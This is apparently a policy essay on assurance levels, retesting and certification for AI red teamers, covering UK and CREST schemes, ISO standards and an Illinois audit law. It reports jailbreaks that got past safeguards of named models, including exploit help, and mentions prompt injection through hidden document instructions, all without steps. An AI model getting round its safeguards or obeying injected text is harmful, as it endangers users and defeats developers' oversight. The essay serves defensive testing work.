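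The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between outsiders who check the developer's own tests, those who apply their own methods, and those who supply missing expertise. Attacks on a model's safeguards belong to the second group. For these, the Forum suggests giving testers the model with representative safeguards, documentation of known flaws, and clear definitions of what the model should refuse. Level 2 adopts all three. The list of known flaws saves time, but both teams at Level 3 must then exclude those flaws from their counts, so the estimated total covers only new flaws.

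The Frontier Model Forum sets no assurance levels and no minimum hours or number of testers. Its members decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders, based on the model, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. The Forum accepts that results depend heavily on testers' skill and lists accreditation as work still to do. Its report does suggest a rough scheme of levels, in which checking the developer's tests may be enough for a model far from dangerous capabilities, while a model near them might also need independent methods. Such a scheme could address a developer's fair objection that fixed minimums waste money on low-risk products.

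According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's AI evaluation institute, INESIA, similarly advises evaluators with limited resources to start with light tests and go deeper if they see signals. A buyer could therefore begin at Level 1 and pay for Level 2 if any attempt succeeds. This works less well where a missed flaw could be catastrophic, because a light test may give no signal if the tester uses the wrong attacks. In those cases, the buyer should start at Level 3.

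Testing the video generator at Level 1 takes 120 hours, which would cost $7,200 in wages at $60 an hour. Level 2 takes 240 hours, or $14,400, and Level 3 takes 1,720 hours, or about $103,000. Level 3 wages are about half of Forrester's price for a full-stack assessment, so the scheme seems affordable, although these figures exclude the cost of planted flaws, computing and the firm's overheads.

### When a level runs out

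A certificate describes one version of a product on one set of dates. These rules would fit the illustrative scheme:

| What changes | Effect | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| The model, by replacement or retraining | Cancels the level | Everything |
| A filter or other safeguard | Suspends results for the harms it affects | Partial |
| A tool, data connection or type of output | Cancels results for the harms it affects and may add new ones | Full procedure for those harms |
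| Publication of a new attack on similar products | Suspends results for that harm | Testers try the attack and its variants |
| Nothing for six months | The level expires | Everything |

A new model invalidates all earlier assurance because any weakness can get better or worse from one model to the next. OpenAI reports that on one set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol matched its predecessor on most kinds of disallowed content, but its safety score on difficult prompts about gore was 0.708, down from its predecessor's 0.800. A retest of only the harms that the developer had worked on could have missed this drop.

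Filters change more often, sometimes within days of release. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. By 12 June the US government knew of a method, found by Amazon researchers, for getting past some of its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. CAISI, a US government testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Because a new filter can flag more harmless requests, a partial retest should also measure how many legitimate requests it refuses.

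The certifier should also check that the tested version is the one customers get. After UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them, but OpenAI reports that a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. A certificate based on that test would have described safeguards that OpenAI had already changed.

Suppose the developer of the video generator installs a new filter for real people's faces. Two testers, at 32 hours each, could do a partial retest in five parts:

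1. Rerun every attack that worked before, several times each.
2. Try close variations of those attacks.
3. Make 300 new attempts to misuse a real person's likeness.
4. Submit 300 harmless requests and count the refusals.
5. Spend a day each searching freely for new attacks.

The free search should stay in the procedure, even though it is easy to cut. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, neither old jailbreaks nor systematic variations of earlier attacks produced a working exploit, but searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. Those searches were often done with access to the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies. Four private organisations with less access found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, though OpenAI doesn't state whether its own discoveries would have met them.

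The 300 attempts must be new because a developer can train a filter on the old ones. OpenAI used a weaker version of this precaution for Astra. Half the prompts in a fixed jailbreak test came from an attacking model whose attacks OpenAI had not used in training.

One success in the new batch shouldn't cancel the earlier result, because a batch of 300 has a 45% chance of at least one success even if the true rate is only 0.2%. Three or more successes would be a better trigger. A filter with a true rate of 0.2% would reach three about 2% of the time, and one whose rate had risen to 3% would reach three more than 99% of the time. A filter at 1% would reach three a little over half the time, so the rule is good at catching large failures but can miss smaller ones.

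A level also needs an expiry date because attackers' knowledge and tools change even if the product doesn't. Anthropic's July 2026 draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives a discoverability score of 0 to a technique that takes months of specialist work to find, and the full score to a public one. The draft also rates how much a jailbreak helps an attacker beyond the tools available at the time. A jailbreak that finds a famous software flaw would have been serious in 2021, before other tools could find it, but rates zero today. A severity grade on a certificate can therefore become too low if a secret technique leaks, or too high if public tools become able to do the same thing.

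Six months is a guess, based loosely on the interval over which UK AISI saw such a large change between systems. The period should be the same at every level because new attacks appear just as fast after a Level 3 test as after a Level 1 test, even though the Level 3 test finds more.

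## Who certifies, and who accepts the result

An assurance level is useful only if an organisation awards it under fixed rules and buyers, regulators and AI companies accept it. The organisation could certify individual testers, certify the procedure they follow, or accredit the firm that employs them. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares these three routes for AI assurance as a whole, which includes red teaming, bias checks and audits of how a company manages its AI.

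### Persons, processes or firms

The UK government decided to start with individuals. It counted more than 524 companies in the UK AI assurance market and estimated that the sector employed 12,500 people, but customers had no easy way to judge their work. Some certificates already existed, but the government found it difficult to establish how good they were, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

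A certificate or a place on a professional register would let firms show that they hire skilled people and help newcomers judge which training is worth paying for. BCS, the professional body for IT, had already called for registration. The UK Cyber Security Council offered a working model, since it assesses security professionals against a general standard and recognises specialisms within it. The government suggests AI auditing as the first specialism because it is more mature than the rest of the field.

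Certifying processes would mean giving a quality mark to a procedure, such as a firm's method for testing a model's performance. The government thinks the market is not ready for this. Many relevant standards are new and few firms have adopted them, so a certificate could suggest agreement that does not exist. Firms also combine procedures differently for each client, and a certified procedure is hard to change when practice improves. The government cites a 2021 survey on Common Criteria as a warning about cost and delay. In that survey, certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms did not take part because of the price. If red-teaming results expire after six months, as in the example scheme, a certifier could still be reviewing the procedure when the first results expired.

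The government objects to accrediting firms because their services differ so much that general requirements would be hard to write, and because few standards exist to check them against. It considers accredited certification of a firm's management system more feasible in the near term. UKAS was then piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. BSI (2025), the British standards body, announced in November 2025 that it was the first to gain UKAS accreditation for this work. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company manages its AI in an orderly way, but it is not evidence that the company's testers can find flaws.

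Missing standards may be just as much of a problem for certifying people, because an examiner also needs agreed content. The government partly accepts this. It says it is too early to create a regulated profession and wants a code of ethics and a skills framework first. However, certifying people is easier in red teaming than in most assurance work, because an examiner can plant flaws in a model and count how many a tester finds without deciding which search method is best, a decision that certifying a procedure would require.

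A mature scheme can use all three routes together. The *CHECK Scheme Standard*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), sets requirements for the companies that carry out penetration tests under its scheme, their testing method and their reports. The scheme also defines roles for team members.

### The UK consortium

To build the profession, the government convened the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which it launched in June 2026 for an initial year. BCS leads it, and the other core members are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. By the end of the year BCS expects the consortium to deliver:

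- a framework of the skills that assurance professionals need
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering people who follow it
- requirements on what information developers should give to assurance providers
- recommendations on data standards and on making the framework work abroad
- a vision paper on how the occupation could become a recognised profession

So far the consortium has produced plans and drafts. techUK's *One year on* (2026), a page for the trade association's late September event, describes the code, the skills framework and the information map as under way. It adds that the sector still has no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. A scheme designer therefore can't yet adopt the UK framework but can still try to influence it.

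The choice between certification and registration is also still open, according to BCS. A registrar keeps a public list of people who accept a code of conduct, and can remove people from it. Red teaming probably needs both, because a tester who passes every skills test may still sell details of a client's unrepaired flaws.

The framework may turn out too general for red teamers. Research by the government and the Alan Turing Institute found that auditors who work on governance need more leadership and strategy skills, while those who do technical assessments need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. Even the technical description doesn't cover checking a video for harm across frames. Unless the consortium adds a specialism for testers, with endorsements for types of model and subjects of harm, a red teamer could meet the framework without showing any skill at attacking a system.

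Some members also have an interest in the outcome. BSI sells certification, BCS would be an obvious candidate to run a register, and UKAS would accredit the certifiers. They understand how such schemes work, so leaving them out would probably produce a worse framework. The government could limit the conflict of interest by publishing the drafts for comment and letting other organisations compete to run the register.

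### CREST's two AI schemes

CREST, the non-profit security body that also certifies individuals, launched two AI accreditations for firms in 2026. Buyers could easily confuse them. The July scheme covers how a security firm uses AI in its own work, and the August scheme covers whether a firm can test other people's AI systems.

In CREST's announcement of the July scheme, Simpson (2026) describes two additions to CREST's standards. The first is a section on responsible AI use in the general requirements for companies, covering governance, oversight and transparency. The second is an annex on AI-enabled penetration testing, which CREST sums up as assurance that testers use AI in a "controlled, authorised and professionally supervised way". The requirements build on principles CREST had already published, under which a firm tells clients when its use of AI may affect the service, data handling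 or the client's risk. In CREST's research, 69% of penetration-testing providers already used AI.

The annex is optional. In Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, says the accreditation falls under CREST's existing complaints and disciplinary process, so CREST can act against a firm that breaks the rules. Ten firms had earned the accreditation by September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. It shows that they use AI responsibly when they test, for example, a bank's website, but not that they can test a chatbot.

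For that, a buyer needs CREST's August scheme, Security Testing of AI. According to Tarre, CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, practitioners' competence, testing methods, governance, quality controls, tools, process for identifying AI-specific risks, and the evidence behind its conclusions. The scheme covers the whole system, including the model's instructions, data sources, memory and tools, and other software that its output affects. According to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, non-members can also apply, but every applicant must hold CREST's ordinary penetration-testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time.

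CREST emails its full standards to anyone who fills in a short form, and its public pages outline the basic accreditation. CREST reviews a firm's staff vetting, use of contractors, quality and information-security policies, contracts and complaint handling, and then how the firm prepares, carries out and follows up a test. Abacus (2026), an IT provider, reports that its assessment for penetration testing ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The company had to supply client references and evidence of continuing staff training, and must renew its accreditation every year.

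The accreditation is weaker evidence about individual testers. CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards* explains that a firm's staff do not have to hold CREST qualifications. Assessors look at people's skills, experience and any qualifications, and want the team to have enough suitable people. This leaves room for a gifted tester without certificates, but a firm with three excellent AI testers and thirty ordinary ones could satisfy the assessors and then send a client two of the ordinary ones. A buyer should ask who will do the work and what each tester found in their last assessment.

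The scheme also appears to cover only security. IoT Insider refers to "AI-specific security risks", and neither it nor the other published accounts mention harmful content. An accredited firm should be able to test whether instructions hidden in a document can make the hospital's text summariser leak another patient's file, but the buyer would have no assurance that the firm could notice a missing allergy or a biased social history in a summary. The gap is larger for the image-to-video generator, because most of the harms in the example scheme concern what the clips show.

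### The chain of trust

A buyer who relies on a certified tester also relies on whoever certified the tester and whoever checked the certifier. International standards define each of these relationships.

| Link | What a buyer relies on it for | Standard | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Finding and reporting flaws | The scheme's examination | The certifying body |
| Certifying body | Fair examinations and independent decisions | ISO/IEC 17024 | The accreditor |
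| Laboratory or testing firm | Sound methods, competent staff and accurate reports | ISO/IEC 17025 | The accreditor |
| Accreditor | Proper checks on certifiers and laboratories | ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditors from other countries |

ISO/IEC 17024 requires a body that certifies people to analyse the job, define the competence it needs, examine candidates against that definition and set rules for renewal. The 2012 edition treats offering both training and certification as a threat to impartiality, and allows a certifier to do both only if it keeps them separate. The certifier may not suggest that buying its course gives candidates an advantage, or make that course compulsory when an equivalent exists. An examiner normally has to wait two years before examining someone they have taught.

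These rules would require changes to some of the AI red-teaming certificates on sale. Hack The Box, for example, could no longer require its own course once an equivalent existed. EC-Council already accepts experience instead of a course.

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to validate any method it invents, authorise named staff for particular tests, estimate the uncertainty in its results and compare them with other laboratories' results. Accreditation covers only specific work. For example, UKAS (2025) lists the IT-security testing for which the accounting firm KPMG is accredited and the documents KPMG tests against, with version numbers and dates.

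A red-teaming firm therefore can't expect accreditation for "red teaming" in general and would need a written procedure. The Level 1 test in the example scheme would easily meet that requirement. The free search at Levels 2 and 3 is harder to validate because two good teams will search differently. A laboratory could instead validate the result by showing over several trials that its teams find a stated share of planted flaws.

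Accreditors check certifiers and laboratories by inspection. UKAS's guide to its assessments lists an initial assessment, regular surveillance and witnessed assessments, in which UKAS staff watch the body at work. Assessors can watch only a sample of the work. Suppose a laboratory runs 40 tests a year, four of them carelessly, and assessors watch two chosen at random. Their chance of seeing a careless one is 1 − (36/40 × 35/39), or about 19%, and it would be lower if testers take more care when watched. Blind tests with planted flaws, like those ISO/IEC describe for proficiency testing, would probably catch more careless work.

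If a certifier marks examinations with AI, the AI system also needs to be inspected. UKAS's *The use of Artificial Intelligence AI technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2025) advises accredited bodies to name someone who decides whether an AI system is fit for purpose, and to review the system's performance regularly. For a red-teaming exam, that review should include comparing the AI's marks with those of human markers.

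### Who pays whom

Conflicts of interest arise at every level because those being assessed usually pay the assessor. Candidates pay the certifier, developers pay the laboratory, and certifiers and laboratories pay the accreditor. A certifier that fails many candidates may lose business to a more lenient one, and a laboratory that writes harsh reports may not get the next contract.

An industry body has another conflict of interest. Sims, in *CREST introduces inaugural AI additions to cyber security standards*, describes CREST as representing the global security industry, and CREST developed the July requirements with that industry through its AI Working Group. Practitioners know what good testing involves, which makes the requirements more realistic, but they also have a reason to prefer requirements they already meet. A complaints process helps only after a client notices bad work, and clients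 who need accreditation usually can't reliably notice a missed flaw.

Having different people teach, examine and decide who is certified is a partial remedy. Another is an impartiality committee, on which outsiders review the certifier's decisions. The UKAS guide includes requirements for one. Publishing the certifier's pass rate and its certificate holders' average detection rate on planted flaws each year would also help, because anyone could then see if the certification was becoming easier.

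### What the law asks

Illinois has gone furthest towards making competence a legal condition for people who check AI companies. Its SB 315, enacted in July 2026, is the first US law to require independent audits of large AI developers. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), annual audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.

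The auditor needs "demonstrated competence". According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), that includes experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. This requirement covers the firm's hiring record and doesn't measure the experts' skill, so a firm that had once hired a well-known researcher might meet it. A personal credential with a measured detection rate would be much stronger evidence of competence.

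The law is stricter about independence. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The audit report must list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the method used and the information reviewed, and the lead auditor signs it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can switch to another after a critical report. At Brundage and colleagues' higher assurance levels, someone other than the developer would pay the auditor.

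The law probably won't create much work for red teamers directly. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, including by following its own published safety framework, and whether its internal controls work. An auditor could do that largely from documents and interviews. Technical experts would matter when a developer had promised thorough testing in its framework and the auditor had to decide whether the tests were thorough.

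Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or institutional independence. It advises developers to start looking for auditors early and to consider security auditors who could acquire the expertise by 2028. A credential for AI testers could help such firms if it existed by then, but a certifier that needed a year to pilot its exam and another to gain accreditation would have to start now.

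The EU's AI Office planned a workshop on evaluators' qualifications for July 2026. Its eventual position matters outside Europe because the largest developers sell inside and outside Europe and would like to use one set of evaluators. Under the EU's Code of Practice, an evaluator's record can be enough to qualify them. If Illinois auditors came to rely on examinations instead, the same evaluator might have to meet both requirements.

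### Recognition across borders

Governments already accept one another's security evaluations under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, so a product certified in one member country does not need a second evaluation in the others. Some members issue certificates and undergo periodic assessment by the rest, while others only accept certificates. Laboratories in the issuing countries normally need accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 or an equivalent.

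Members of the arrangement generally have to recognise evaluations only up to EAL2, a limit lowered from EAL4 in 2014. If a smartcard is certified at EAL5 in one country, other members have to recognise only the part of the evaluation that corresponds to EAL2. The limit is EAL4 for products evaluated against a collaborative protection profile, a set of requirements and tests that members have developed together for one type of product.

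The lower limit makes sense because a laboratory evaluating at EAL2 mostly follows set steps that a second laboratory could repeat. Results at higher levels depend more on whether the evaluators thought of the right attack, which a foreign government can't easily check from a report. A smaller group of European countries accepts higher levels for specialised products such as smartcards, where their laboratories have long shared methods for rating attacks.

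An AI scheme could follow the same order. Countries could begin by accepting Level 1 results, since another laboratory can draw 300 new attempts from the same bank and see whether it gets a similar rate. They could accept Levels 2 and 3 once the laboratories had examined the same planted-flaw targets and found similar numbers of flaws. That might take years for a new type of model that only three laboratories in the world test.

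A country can also accept another country's test evidence more easily than its judgement of that evidence, because a clip that mocks a religious figure may be illegal in one country and ordinary satire in another. The receiving country could accept the recorded attempts and outputs but have local raters regrade them. At two minutes a clip, regrading the 1,200 clips from a Level 1 test of the video generator once would take 40 hours, a third of the original work.

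According to Latham & Watkins, Illinois can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as substantially equivalent to its own law, and a developer who complies with the federal one then counts as complying with both. If the federal government adopted an audit requirement with weaker rules on auditor competence, Illinois would have to decide whether to treat it as equivalent.

### Buyers, insurers and AI companies

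A credential can also gain recognition without any law. techUK reports that investors want assurance evidence before they invest, that insurers are considering assurance when deciding on cover, and that procurement teams increasingly write AI governance into contracts. This is not yet a demand for certified red teamers, since a contract might require evidence that someone tested the product but not evidence of the testers' skill.

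The Bank of England has shown how a regulator can make recognition matter. Its guide to simulated attacks on financial institutions, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, covers both CREST's accreditation of firms and certified individuals. RegTech Analyst's *Prism Infosec joins elite CBEST group to secure UK banks* reports that only 16 firms worldwide held the accreditation when Prism joined them. A bank can be fairly confident in a list that short, but it has few firms to choose from, and a new firm has to be accredited before it can do the work.

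Insurers have a better reason than most buyers to find out whether certified testing works, because they pay when it fails. They could compare claims from clients who used certified testers and clients who did not. But if 2% of clients normally claim each year and certified testing halves that, an insurer would need about 2,300 clients in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference in one year. The groups would also have to be otherwise similar, since companies that pay for certified testing may be more careful generally. For now, an insurer is more likely to treat a certificate as a sign of a careful client than as proof that the testing worked.

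AI companies decide which outsiders get more access than ordinary users. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI began a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified security professionals wider access to its models for defensive work. A recognised credential could save companies from assessing every applicant themselves, and it might help testers who lack contacts at a laboratory get access.

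An AI company needs to assess a tester's trustworthiness as well as their skill, because a skilled tester with bad intentions would gain more from a model without filters than a novice would. An identity check and a record of conduct matter as much as an exam result. The company should also be able to withdraw access quickly, and a register would help if its operator told AI companies as soon as it suspended someone. The credential should limit access by subject, so that an endorsement for video models doesn't allow someone to question an unfiltered model about pathogens.

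Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, a company that makes a frontier model available mainly for research, development or evaluation has not "deployed" it. A developer can therefore give outside testers a model before release without having to produce the transparency report that the law requires before deployment.

### Is it too early?

Supporters of immediate certification argue that buyers can't tell who is competent. The professionals' uneven results on the university network are good evidence that testers differ. The tools are no easier to judge. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

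Better testers can also leave the market when buyers can't judge the quality of a test. Suppose a careful test costs a firm $20,000 and a superficial one costs $8,000. Buyers value them at $24,000 and $10,000 but can't tell them apart, and they think half the firms are careful. They will pay at most $17,000, the average of the two values. Careful firms lose $3,000 on each job at that price, so they cut corners or leave, and buyers are left with superficial tests. The economist George Akerlof described this pattern in the used car market in 1970. A credential that reliably identified careful firms would let buyers pay them up to $24,000.

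A credential that superficial firms can also earn raises everyone's costs and leaves buyers as uninformed as before. Critics worry that this will happen while methods are immature. Researchers still disagree about what counts as a successful attack, and ISO and IEC have only begun to write their specification on red teaming. An examiner who settles on a method now may reward testers for using outdated attacks, and firms that have paid for the certificate will resist changing the method.

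Benson told Infosecurity Magazine that CREST wanted to launch its July scheme as soon as it could, and that accreditation would mean less if members had to wait a few more months for it. The urgency is reasonable, since 85% of the providers in CREST's research expected clients to demand more openness about their use of AI. But the July scheme covers how firms use AI, and rules for that are easier to write than rules for judging whether firms can find unknown flaws.

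Cost is a more serious objection for small firms. Suppose accreditation, including staff time, costs $30,000 a year. A firm that does 100 tests a year can recover this by adding $300 to each, but a firm that does five must add $6,000, nearly doubling the price of a Level 1 test with $7,200 in wages. *CREST introduces a staged pathway for advancement to globally-recognised CREST cybersecurity accreditation*, in the Journal of Cyber Policy, describes a route for firms that aren't ready, which gives them two or four years to reach full accreditation, depending on where they start. This spreads out the work, but clients that insist on full accreditation will still turn these firms away until they finish.

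Certifying people burdens small firms less because the cost grows with the number of testers, and a tester who changes firms keeps the certificate. It also avoids part of the problem with immature methods, provided the exam measures what testers find and lets them choose the method. The government's order therefore seems right for red teaming, though its reasons concern the whole assurance market.

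The strongest objections apply to making a certificate compulsory too early. A poor certificate wastes money, and if it is compulsory, it also keeps good testers out. Before requiring one, a regulator could wait until certified testers had found clearly more planted flaws than uncertified testers in two successive rounds on new targets. Even then, it could accept uncertified testers who did as well on the same planted-flaw check.
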